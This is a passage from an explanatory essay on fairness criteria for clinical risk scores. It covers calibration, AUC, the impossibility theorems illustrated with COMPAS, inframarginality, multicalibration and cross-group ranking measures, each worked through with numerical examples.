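In group A, a case with score r outranks the share of non-cases who score below r, which is 3r² − 2r³. The AUC is the average of this share over all of the group's cases:

∫ 3r² × (3r² − 2r³) dr = 9/5 − 1 = 0.80

Replacing each risk r in group A with 1 − r, and swapping cases with non-cases, gives group B, so group B's AUC is also 0.80. An auditor who checked calibration and ranking accuracy in each group would find no difference between them.

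The one warning sign in the table is that non-cases in group A have exactly the same distribution of scores as cases in group B, so a case from B outranks a non-case from A only half the time.

### The same score at a cut-off

Now suppose the board's nurses phone everyone with a score of 0.8 or more. They would call 1 − 0.8² = 36% of group A (1,080 patients) and 0.2² = 4% of group B (120 patients). Group A would get 90% of the calls, although it has only two-thirds of the cases.

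Sensitivity is the area under each group's curve for cases from 0.8 upwards:

Group A: 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or 976 of 2,000 cases

Group B: 1 − (3 × 0.8² − 2 × 0.8³) = 0.104, or 104 of 1,000 cases

The false positive rate is the corresponding area under the curve for non-cases. In group A, this curve is the same as the one just used for B's cases, so the rate is 0.104, or 104 of 1,000 non-cases. In group B, the rate is 0.2³ = 0.008, or 16 of 2,000 non-cases.

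Other cut-offs give different figures, but the gaps remain.

| Cut-off | Group A's share of calls | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 48.8% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 0.8% |

Group A's share of the calls is (1 + t)/2 at a cut-off of t, so it matches the group's share of cases only when t is one-third.

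Which group has the stronger complaint depends on what happens to patients who score above the cut-off. If nurses phone them and the call helps, group B has the stronger complaint, because the nurses miss nine in ten of its cases. If a surgeon instead refused to operate on them, group A would have the stronger complaint, because its non-cases would be 13 times as likely as group B's to be refused an operation needlessly.

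The positive predictive value, the share of patients above the cut-off who turn out to be cases, also differs between the groups. At a cut-off of 0.8, it is 976 of 1,080 in group A (90.4%) and 104 of 120 in group B (86.7%). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that this can happen with a well-calibrated score. It happens here because, among patients above the cut-off, those in group A tend to have higher scores.

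### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Most measures of fairness between groups belong to one of three families. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2024) defines each family for both decisions and scores. In the table, R is the score, G the group and Y the outcome, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

| Criterion | Formal statement | What it requires | In the example |
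|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | R ⊥ G | The scores have the same spread in both groups | Fails: the average score is 0.67 in A and 0.33 in B |
| Separation | R ⊥ G, given Y | Cases have the same spread of scores in both groups, and so do non-cases | Fails: cases average 0.75 in A and 0.50 in B, non-cases 0.50 and 0.25 |
| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ G, given R | Patients with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in both groups | Holds |

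Sufficiency requires patients with the same score to have the same outcome rate in every group. Calibration within groups is stricter because that rate must also equal the score. Separation of a score requires sensitivity and false positive rates to be equal across groups at every possible cut-off.

When base rates differ, a useful score can't meet even two of these criteria unless it predicts perfectly. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove this for all three pairs in *The Pokémon Theorem*. They trace the argument back to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and found that the definitions conflicted.

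The conflict between separation and sufficiency became famous because of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been labeled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate regardless of race. Both claims were accurate, and two mathematical results explain how that is possible.

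Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied three conditions on the score itself: calibration within groups, the same average score for cases in both groups, and the same average score for non-cases in both groups. They proved that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Separation implies both conditions on averages, so a calibrated score can satisfy separation only under the same circumstances.

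The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to its number of cases, because ten patients with a score of 0.3 contribute three points and, on average, three cases. Let x be the average score of non-cases and y the average score of cases, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Then, in the example:

Group A: 1,000x + 2,000y = 2,000

Group B: 2,000x + 1,000y = 1,000

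The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every non-case scores 0 and every case scores 1. With equal base rates, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved an approximate version: a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

Chouldechova studied the decision instead. At any cut-off, the false positive rate (FPR), the positive predictive value (PPV), sensitivity and the base rate p must satisfy

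FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

The first factor is 2 in group A and 1/2 in group B. If both groups had the same predictive value and the same sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to be four times as high in group A as in group B, unless the cut-off produced no false positives at all. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years, so any cut-off with equal predictive values would produce unequal error rates.

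Independence also conflicts with each of the other two measures. If both groups had the same distribution of scores, and each score corresponded to the same admission rate in both, the groups would have the same base rate, but their base rates differ. Independence and separation conflict because group A has two cases for every non-case and group B has the reverse. Suppose cases have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do non-cases. The overall distributions can then match only if cases and non-cases score the same, which would make the score useless for predicting admission.

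These theorems establish that some unfairness must remain but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, found a formula for the amount. It applies to any score that is calibrated for all patients taken together. Add up the gaps between the groups in average score, among cases and among non-cases, and the gaps in calibration, each with a weight for how many patients of both groups it affects. The total always equals

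mean squared error × (group A's share of cases − group A's share of non-cases)

In the example, the total is 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18. Calibration is perfect, so the total consists entirely of gaps in average score. If better inputs halved the board's mean squared error, the total would also halve. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of gap for another. When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, those that reduced one gap tended to widen another, and the total grew because accuracy fell. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the formula, so a small total does not guarantee that every gap is small.

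### What the theorems do not rule out

These results don't show that a calibrated score must rank one group less accurately, or that it can never produce equal error rates at a cut-off, though people often read them that way. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, explains separation as equal true and false positive rates, then describes it as incompatible with calibration whenever base rates differ, except in highly restrictive cases. A reader could easily draw either conclusion from that description.

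Petersen and colleagues reject both conclusions. The example shows that calibration within groups is compatible with equal AUC, since very different distributions of scores can produce the same AUC. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, however, a calibrated score cannot also satisfy separation, because separation requires the distributions themselves to match.

The theorems about error rates apply when calibration and equal error rates are both required of the score, or both required of the decision. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) instead required calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decision, and worked out when a score can meet both requirements at a given cut-off.

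In the example, a calibrated score can have the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both groups, but only if patients with different risks are given the same score. In group B, the 270 patients with a true risk of 0.7 or more have an average risk of 0.8. The board could give all of them a score of 0.8, which keeps the score calibrated and puts them all on the nurses' list. They include 216 cases and 54 non-cases, for a sensitivity of 21.6% and a false positive rate of 2.7%. To match those rates in group A, the list could include only 459 of its patients, of whom 432 are cases. The board would have to give everyone else in group A a shared score of about 0.62, their average risk.

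The score is now calibrated, and the error rates are equal. But the nurses reach 648 cases instead of 1,080, and at least 621 patients in group A with a true risk of 0.8 or more no longer get a call. Few health boards would accept these losses, but by Reich and Vijaykumar's conditions, no calibrated score could achieve a higher equal sensitivity at this cut-off. The size of the losses depends on the data, however, and more informative inputs widen the range of equal error rates that a calibrated score can produce. When Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS, they removed the imbalance in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

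### Unequal error rates without unequal treatment

In the original example, the nurses called patients with a true risk of 0.8 or higher and no one below that, whichever group they came from. The error rates differed because group A had many patients far above the cut-off and group B had many far below it.

Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. The treatment of marginal patients, those right at the cut-off, shows what standard the decision-maker applies. Error rates also average over patients whose risk is so high or so low that no plausible change in the cut-off would affect them.

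In *Evaluating algorithmic fairness in the presence of clinical guidelines*, Foryciarz, Pfohl and colleagues describe patients who each have either a 5% or a 50% risk of a disease, and doctors can easily tell which. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in one group have the higher risk, compared with 500 of 1,000 in another, and a drug is worth taking at a risk of 10% or more. Doctors treat everyone at 50% and nobody at 5%, which is the best decision for each patient. In the first group, 100 cases occur among the 200 treated patients and 40 among the 800 untreated patients, so sensitivity is 71% and the false positive rate is 12%. In the second group, the figures are 91% and 34%. Moving the cut-off to 20% or 40% would not change any of these figures.

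The same researchers found a similar pattern when they built models of ten-year cardiovascular risk from six American cohort studies. Recalibrating the model for each group improved calibration in every group at one of the guideline's treatment thresholds, but widened the gaps in error rates. Training the model to equalise error rates narrowed those gaps by making its risk estimates wrong, so a doctor following the guideline would have treated patients from different groups at different true risks.

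Group rates can also hide unequal treatment. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes imaginary police who search "blue" drivers when the chance of finding something illegal reaches 25%, but "red" drivers only when it reaches 30%. This lower threshold puts blue drivers at a disadvantage. Yet the usual statistics, the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that succeed, point to discrimination against red drivers, because the spread of risk differs between the two groups.

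Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that inframarginality makes the impossibility theorems less troubling than they appear. In their view, the theorems mostly show that flawed criteria conflict with one another, and it is usually better to estimate risk as accurately as possible and treat people at similar risk alike. They acknowledge that a single cut-off is right for everyone only if errors have about the same consequences for everyone, and that scarce resources complicate matters.

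Both conditions matter in health care. A 10% cut-off for a drug may be the level of risk above which its benefits outweigh its harms, in which case a patient below it loses nothing by going without. But if the health board chose 0.8 because it had only enough nurses for 1,200 calls, a patient at 0.75 might have gained a great deal from a call, and group B's low sensitivity means that members of the group did not get help they needed.

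The example also depends on knowing everyone's true risk. A real auditor who found sensitivities of 49% and 10% would first have to rule out the possibility that the score understates group B's risks.

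## The view that a score should be equally accurate for every group

An auditor can check whether a score is equally accurate for every group by comparing scores with outcomes in each group. People who hold the first of the three positions consider this comparison the proper fairness audit of a score. Petersen and colleagues treat a score as a source of information about patients. In their view, a score is fair if it gives users about equally good information for each group, and the hospital's use of that information needs a separate audit.

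### Why audit the score by itself

Cut-offs depend on capacity, so a rural clinic with one nurse and a city hospital with forty may use very different cut-offs for the same score. In the worked example, the gap in sensitivity between the two groups was about 10 percentage points at a cut-off of 0.2 and about 38 at 0.5. A developer who audited the score at one of these cut-offs would have learned little about a hospital that used the other. Calibration and AUC do not depend on the cut-off.

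To compare error rates, an auditor must also decide how much each kind of error matters. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have the same base rate. A clinic misses 10 cases in group A and 30 in group B, and makes 200 needless calls in group A and 100 in group B. If one missed case is as bad as two needless calls, group A is served worse (220 units of harm against 160). If it is as bad as ten, group B is served worse (400 against 300). At five, the groups are level. An auditor who reports only the gap in sensitivity has in effect given needless calls no weight. Petersen and colleagues object to this hidden assumption, and one score may serve several purposes with different weights.

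Statisticians usually separate estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it. Keeping the two apart in a fairness audit helps to locate the fault. If patients in one district miss out on care because the score understates their risk, the developer should correct the score. If the score is right but the clinic has set its cut-off too high, changing the score would give doctors false information and leave the cut-off uncorrected.

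Some scores are used without a fixed decision rule to audit. General practitioners use SPARRA as they see fit, so an auditor has to invent a cut-off to calculate its error rates.

These arguments are strongest for a score with many uses. They are much weaker when doctors use a score to prescribe a drug at a published risk of 10%, because the cut-off is known and the guideline writers have already weighed the harms against the benefits.

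### Equal epistemic value

Petersen and colleagues call their standard "equal epistemic value", where epistemic value means how useful a model is for predicting patients' true risks. The standard requires similar calibration and ranking accuracy in every group.

Neither calibration nor discrimination is enough on its own. A model that returns only base rates is calibrated but uninformative. A model that gave 0.51 to every patient who will have a stroke and 0.49 to everyone else would rank them perfectly, but a doctor would think they all had a roughly even chance of a stroke.

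A single measure of overall accuracy could hide such differences. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, depends on both calibration and ranking. Two groups could therefore have the same Brier score even if the model was poorly calibrated for one and ranked patients poorly in the other. For this reason, Petersen and colleagues want calibration and ranking measured separately.

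They tested the standard on a national registry of people aged 15 and over, with data from 2000 to 2018. The cases were people whom a medical practitioner had diagnosed with major depression in a given year, and the controls had no such diagnosis that year. The researchers formed two separate cohorts of about 240,000 people each, half cases and half controls. They trained a model on one cohort, then used a third of the other to calibrate it and the rest to test it. The model used no medical history, only demographic data: age, gender, income, education, region, migration background, marital status, living alone, changes of address and a few others.

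They then combined up to three of eight characteristics to define groups, such as immigrants on low incomes who live alone, and examined all 886 that had at least 2,000 people in the test data.

Overall, the calibration error was below 0.01, so predicted risks were typically within about one percentage point of observed rates. The less well calibrated groups tended to be small. The AUC was above 0.7 overall but ranged from 0.6 to 0.75 across groups, a wide spread given that 0.5 is no better than chance. For some groups, then, the predicted risks were well calibrated but did not distinguish very well between people who had the outcome and those who didn't.

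This affected who would get help first. As in the blood test example, a calibrated model gives very high scores to few people in a hard-to-predict group. Petersen and colleagues found that people in groups with higher AUCs tended to have more extreme scores. A service that worked down from the highest scores would reach people in those groups earlier.

The study used stored data, and no service used the model to allocate care. Half of the people in the data had depression, far more than in any real population, so the low calibration error applies only to that artificial mix. The outcome was a recorded diagnosis, so people with depression who never saw a doctor counted as healthy.

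### The argument from coins

Philosophers have asked which of these statistical measures fairness requires. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested eleven of them on an imaginary case. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and goes at random to room A or room B. A predictor reads the label and reports that number as the risk that the person's coin will land heads. If the number is above 0.5, it also predicts heads. Nobody could predict better, and the room plays no part in the prediction, so Hedden considers the predictor perfectly fair.

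| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Heads people | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of heads people missed | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The predictor passes only one of the eleven measures, calibration within groups. It fails the other ten even though the base rates are equal and the impossibility theorems therefore do not apply. Hedden reasons that if a perfectly fair predictor can fail a measure, fairness can't require that measure.

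That argument rules out the alternatives to calibration but doesn't support calibration itself. Hedden supports it because he thinks a given score should be the same evidence about a person whatever their group. If the same score went with different outcome rates in women and men, a doctor would have to read it differently for each sex. Elzayn and Goldin add that anyone who knew of such a gap would have an incentive to treat people differently because of their group. But Hedden doubts that calibration is enough for fairness, and he accepts that failing the other measures can be evidence that something is wrong.

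Petersen and colleagues cite Hedden in support of calibration, but the coin example counts against the other half of their standard. AUC was not among the eleven measures, but counting ties as half, it is 0.80 in room A and 0.60 in room B, even though the predictor uses all the information there is. Petersen and colleagues reject separation partly because a model that returned everyone's true risk could fail it, but such a model could also fail to have equal AUC across groups. A gap in AUC is therefore better treated as a reason to look for missing inputs than as proof of unfairness. Adding medical histories might have narrowed the gap in the depression registry, whereas no additional input could narrow it in the coin rooms.

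*People are not coins* (2022), a reply to Hedden, argues that the coin example applies only to a limited extent, because a coin's label describes that coin, whereas most predictive models estimate a person's risk from the records of other people. A summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site concludes that the measures Hedden rejected could still be necessary in some cases.

Hedden had partly anticipated this. In a second version of the example, the predictor can be any calibrated algorithm, such as one for loan defaults, and only the assignment to rooms is random. The other measures can still fail. But a random room assignment does not affect what is in people's records, whereas income and ethnicity affect who gets a diagnosis and how accurately an oximeter reads. The example refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but it gives a hospital little reason to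 assume that its own unequal error rates are harmless.

Calibration has critics too. Loi and Heitz conclude in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) that violating calibration is unfair in some cases and not in others. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the idea that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. In Hu's example, eight equally large groups all have a score of 8 out of 10 but have the outcome at different rates.

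| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, because the average risk is 80% for Black people, White people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. It is not calibrated by sex, because the average risk is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a 20-year-old White woman, has a risk of 80% when classed by race or by age alone, 67.5% when classed by sex alone, and 70% when classed by all three. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which arises because a person belongs to many groups with different rates.

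Checking more groups doesn't fully solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group. With any other score, one can form a group out of the people it gets wrong. Hu's argument is a good reason to stop telling patients that a score calibrated by race means the same for each of them. It is a weaker reason to stop checking groups, because the women's average of 67.5% is an error that a developer could find and correct.

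### A calibrated score that ignores information

A score's errors within a group can be large enough to exclude the whole group from care. Suppose districts A and B each have 1,000 patients. In each district, 200 patients were in hospital last year and each have a 60% risk of an emergency admission, while the other 800 each have a 10% risk, so the base rate is 20% in both districts. A model uses last year's hospital stays in district A but ignores them in district B, where it gives everyone a score of 20%.

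Districts A and B have exactly the same patients, and the score is perfectly calibrated in each. If nurses visit everyone with a score above 40%, they will see 200 patients in district A, including 120 of its 200 cases, and nobody in district B.

This differs from the earlier blood test example, in which the test itself was less informative for one group. Here the information is equally good in both districts, but the model uses it only in district A. The AUC is 0.75 in district A and 0.50 in district B, so an auditor who followed Petersen and colleagues would notice a problem. The auditor could not tell the cause from the gap alone, because residents of district B might have had similar risks to one another. The auditor could find the cause by looking only at the patients in district B who were in hospital last year, whose predicted risk is 20% but whose actual rate is 60%.

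This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender whose algorithm is designed to maximise returns. People in one community are unlikely to repay on average, so the algorithm distinguishes between borrowers elsewhere but gives everyone in that community the same low probability of repaying. Those who would have repaid can't get a loan.

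### Calibration across many overlapping groups

Their answer is multicalibration, which means calibration in a large collection of groups at once, including groups that overlap. With C for the collection, ρ for a patient's true risk and α for the largest error allowed, a score R is multicalibrated if, for every group S in C and every score v,

|E[ρ | R = v, patient in S] − v| ≤ α

The average risk among members of any listed group who share a score must be within α of that score. Nobody can observe ρ, so in practice the rate of recorded outcomes takes its place. The full definition also makes an allowance for scores that very few members of a group share.

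The collection can include every group that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as all combinations of four characteristics ("women over 70 with diabetes who live alone", for example). The groups need not be socially or legally recognised, so "patients in district B who were in hospital last year" also qualifies. The method can't protect a group that nobody could identify from the available inputs.

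The algorithm starts with an existing score and sorts patients into cells, each containing the members of one group with about the same score. It looks for a cell where the average score is too far from the observed rate, shifts the scores in that cell towards the rate, and searches again. In district B it would move the 200 patients with a recent hospital stay from 20% to 60%, then the other 800 from 20% to 10%, and stop. If groups overlap, it may need many rounds, because correcting the scores for women can make them less accurate for people over 70.

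Shifting the scores in a cell by their average error lowers the mean squared error by the square of that average error, multiplied by the cell's share of patients. In district B, the mean squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.12. Since it cannot fall below zero, only a limited number of large corrections are possible.

For the same reason, multicalibration need not make a score less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a developer can start from any score, however complex, and get a multicalibrated one with almost no loss of accuracy, measured by squared error. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that multicalibration over a rich enough collection of groups implies accurate predictions, whereas even an uninformative score can be calibrated in the ordinary sense.

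Multicalibration can require a lot of data and computing. The number of records needed for Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original guarantee grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the permitted error, α, shrinks. Halving α multiplies the number of records by about 45. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating the multicalibration error of someone else's score can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated score from scratch, which is a problem for outside auditors.

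In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) adapted one of these recalibration algorithms to two widely used clinical scores, the Pooled Cohort Equations for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for bone fractures. For each score, they had records of more than a million members of Clalit, an Israeli health service. They defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, with at least 5,000 people in each. The correction reduced the variation in average calibration between groups by more than 90% for both scores and hardly changed the AUC. The researchers tested it on the 30% of records they had held back but, as the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* notes, not at another institution.

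A correction that works on one population might fail when patients or practices change. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, examined this with multiaccuracy, a weaker requirement that each group's predictions be right only on average across all its scores. They tested corrected models on populations that differed from the original in place and time or because of migration. Across the two experiments, the correction reduced the groups' mean calibration error by about 72%.

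*In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025) criticises an earlier tool for survival models because adjusting finished predictions reduces their ranking accuracy. It proposes building multicalibration into the training instead. This loss doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns squared error and not the AUC. The results from Clalit suggest that the loss is avoidable when groups are large.

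Equal accuracy is harder to achieve for small groups. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* describes an application with a permitted error of one percentage point and cells as small as 0.1% of the sample. In a dataset of 100,000 patients, a cell that small would contain 100 people. If their true risk were 10%, the observed rate would have a standard error of three percentage points, so some corrections to the score would reflect chance.

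Other researchers use the data to find the groups where a score goes wrong. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, repeatedly split patients at the point where predicted and observed risks differ most. They also estimate what would have happened without treatment, so that a score doesn't appear to overestimate risk when a drug worked. In six models of death after a heart attack, performance consistently varied with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure, much of which an audit by sex and ethnicity alone would have missed.

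Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, group patients who are similar in the features that predict the outcome. One of their tests used synthetic data based on the care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, with the cost score converted into a prediction of chronic illness. They detected no overall error, but the score underpredicted illness in a set of very sick patients that made up a third of the data, and overpredicted it elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in that set, and within it the error also differed between Black and White patients. Better predictions for very sick patients of every race would fix the part of the racial gap in error that comes from over-representation, but perhaps not the rest.

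Modenesi and colleagues could find this because they checked the score against illness rather than cost. A score perfectly multicalibrated against cost would still have understated how ill Black patients were. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration does not address unfair data, and Petersen and colleagues say the same of their own measures.

### When a fair score makes an unfair queue

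Petersen and colleagues make a further concession for scarce resources, suggesting as one possible standard that each group's share of the patients selected should match its share of the cases. For example, if a district has a third of the people who will become ill, it should get a third of the places. The match should hold at every cut-off the service is likely to use.

A score that returns true risks will generally fail this standard. It would pass only if the distributions of scores in the two groups were proportional to each other across all cut-offs, and real risks seldom follow that pattern. Petersen and colleagues measure the shortfall by dividing a group's share of the places by its share of the cases at each cut-off, counting anything above 1 as 1, and averaging the results over the scores in the data. A group that never falls short gets a 1. In the worked example of a perfect score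 applied to two groups, group A gets 0.96 and group B gets 0.67.

Petersen and colleagues conclude that ranking patients directly by predicted risk is likely to be unfair, even with a score that meets both of their requirements. A hospital could adjust the scores until the shares matched, but the adjusted numbers would no longer be risks. A doctor who saw 0.8 for a patient whose real risk was 0.6 might recommend an unnecessary operation. They therefore suggest that a system might report both the estimated risk and a separate suggested place in the queue.

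They leave open how to work out that place. Matching shares of cases treats every case alike, but they point out that two groups can have the same number of cases while the illness is more severe in one of them. Equalising access to a single service could widen health gaps if one group already has worse access to every other service.

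## The view that equal need should mean equal rank

Petersen and colleagues left open how to order a queue when one group's risks are higher than another's. Other researchers audit the queue itself. Patients from every group wait in the same queue, and measuring accuracy separately for each group does not show how its members rank against patients from other groups.

Suppose a nurse has time to phone two of four patients and picks the two with the highest scores. In group A, the patient who will go into hospital scores 0.9 and the other scores 0.6. In group B, the patient who will go into hospital scores 0.5 and the other scores 0.2. The score orders each group perfectly, so the AUC is 1 in both. But the nurse phones both patients in group A, one of whom didn't need the call, and misses the patient in group B who did.

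People who hold this view therefore compare cases from one group with non-cases from another.

### The cross-group AUC

Kallus and Zhou proposed the measure that most of this work builds on, the cross-group AUC or xAUC. For two groups a and b, it is

xAUC(a, b) = P(R₁ᵃ > R₀ᵇ)

where R₁ᵃ is the score of a random case from group a and R₀ᵇ that of a random non-case from group b. The order of the letters matters. In the nurse's queue, xAUC(A, B) is 1, because A's case outranks B's non-case, and xAUC(B, A) is 0. The difference between the two is the xAUC disparity.

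To estimate xAUC(a, b), an auditor pairs every case in group a with every non-case in group b and counts the share of pairs in which the case scores higher:

(number of pairs with the case higher) / (cases in a × non-cases in b)

With 300 cases and 2,000 non-cases there are 600,000 pairs. The estimate is much less precise than it would be with 600,000 independent pairs, because these pairs reuse the same 300 cases. Standard methods for AUC confidence intervals also work here.

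The overall AUC is a weighted average of all these figures, including the ones within groups:

AUC = Σ (a's share of cases) × (b's share of non-cases) × xAUC(a, b)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of groups, and xAUC(a, a) is the AUC within group a. In the nurse's queue each of the four terms has a weight of a quarter, so the overall AUC is their average, 0.75. A small group's cases have little weight in the sum, so the overall AUC can be high even if most of those cases rank below healthy people from a larger group.

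Kallus and Zhou had in mind the COMPAS dispute, in which Northpointe defended its score partly by pointing out that it was about as accurate for Black defendants as for White ones. The model Kallus and Zhou trained on the COMPAS data had an AUC of 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among White defendants. But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was compared with a White defendant who reoffended violently, the model ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. When the races were swapped, it ranked the White defendant as safer 81% of the time.

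Their medical example, which was milder, used data on 4,658 people from the Framingham study, a long-running American study of heart disease, to predict who would develop coronary heart disease within ten years. The AUC was 0.768 for each sex. Men who developed the disease ranked above women who did not in 79.5% of pairs, while women who developed it ranked above men who did not in 73.7%. The standard errors were 1.3 and 2.0 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A second model, trained specifically to rank people well, had about the same gap.

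Kallus and Zhou also defined versions that specify the group of only one person in each pair. One compares a group's cases with all non-cases, and in the Framingham data it was higher for men (0.785) than for women (0.756). Another compares a group's non-cases with all cases, and it was higher for women (0.783) than for men (0.755).

A low figure can reflect ranking errors in both versions, but when high scores bring help, those errors disadvantage the group in one version and favor it in the other. If women who will fall ill often rank below healthy people, women lose out on help they need. If men who will stay healthy often rank above people who will fall ill, men get help they don't need ahead of people who do.

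Developers still use the measure as a target. *FairPOT* (2025), for example, treats a score as fair between two groups if their xAUCs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

### Ranking by who falls ill first

Kallus and Zhou's measure needs a yes-or-no outcome for every patient. But many clinical studies record when an event happened, and some patients leave before anyone knows whether they will have it. Statisticians call these patients censored. For example, a patient who moves away after three healthy years may have a heart attack in the fourth. Counting this patient as healthy would be wrong, and leaving the patient out would discard three years of information.

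Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, adapted the concordance index, the usual measure of ranking accuracy for such data. With T for the time until the event, their cross-group concordance index is

xCI(a, b) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, i in group a, j in group b)

This is the chance that the score ranks a patient from group a above a patient from group b, given that the patient from group a had the event sooner. The estimate uses only pairs whose order is known. If one patient had a stroke in year two and the other was still well in year three, the pair counts, whatever happened to the other patient later.

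Dropping the other pairs can bias the result, because late events are more likely to go unseen. The researchers therefore weight each pair by how likely it was to be observed. Suppose 80% of group a and 50% of group b are still under observation after five years. A pair with an event at that point is counted only if both patients remain, which has a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5). Each counted pair therefore gets a weight of 2.5. The correction assumes that, within a group, patients who leave have the same risk as those who stay. This assumption would fail if patients dropped out because they were getting sicker.

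Their main theoretical result is for a simple model in which the score adds a fixed amount for belonging to one group. A larger addition makes the score better at ranking that group's early cases above the other group's patients, and worse at ranking the other group's early cases above that group's patients. Rankings within each group don't change, so if a developer added ten points to every man's score, an auditor who measured ranking accuracy separately for men and women would see no change.

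One of their experiments comes close to this. They predicted deaths among 7,874 residents aged 50 or over in a Minnesota county, using models with and without sex as an input.

| | Model with sex | Model without sex | Without sex, two blood measurements altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy among men | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy among women | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Man died first: ranked correctly | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
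| Woman died first: ranked correctly | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

When the model included sex, a woman who died before a man ranked below him more often than not. Removing sex almost closed the gap. For the last column, the researchers altered two blood measurements for every woman so that the remaining inputs carried information about sex, and the gap returned. The figures within each sex barely changed throughout.

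The gap was also large for strokes. A standard survival model fitted to data from three American cohort studies was about equally accurate for Black patients (0.72) and White patients (0.75). In pairs of one Black and one White patient, the model ranked the two correctly 83% of the time when the Black patient had a stroke first, but only 62% of the time when the White patient did. Another type of model was right in only 57% of the latter cases, little better than chance.

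### The appeal to Rawls

Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues defend their measure with two principles from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Fair equality of opportunity means that people should have equal chances to succeed whatever their background. They argue that patients in a clinic with similar needs should therefore have similar chances of a correct place in the queue. The difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged, and the researchers take this as a reason to put the sickest first.

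Equal opportunity and the difference principle can conflict in a queue. In the worked example of a perfect score, group A is sicker. Moving group B's cases up until they rank as well as group A's would serve equal opportunity as the researchers describe it, but would push patients in greater danger down the queue. If the patients in most danger are the worst off, the difference principle favours leaving the order alone. The researchers use that principle to argue against giving each group an equal share of care when one is sicker, and much the same objection applies to equalising ranks.

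Proponents of this view also argue that order matters more than calibration when resources are scarce. Their reason, that a perfectly calibrated score could still put patients in entirely the wrong order, is overstated. Within a group, patients with higher calibrated scores have the outcome more often, so at worst the score fails to distinguish between them. However, calibration does not prevent one group's cases from ranking below another group's non-cases, so that part of their argument holds.

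### One number for each group

Four groups produce 16 cross-group figures, and an auditor who compares every pair may not know which gap to worry about. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest figure, which identifies the worst comparison but leaves out the rest.

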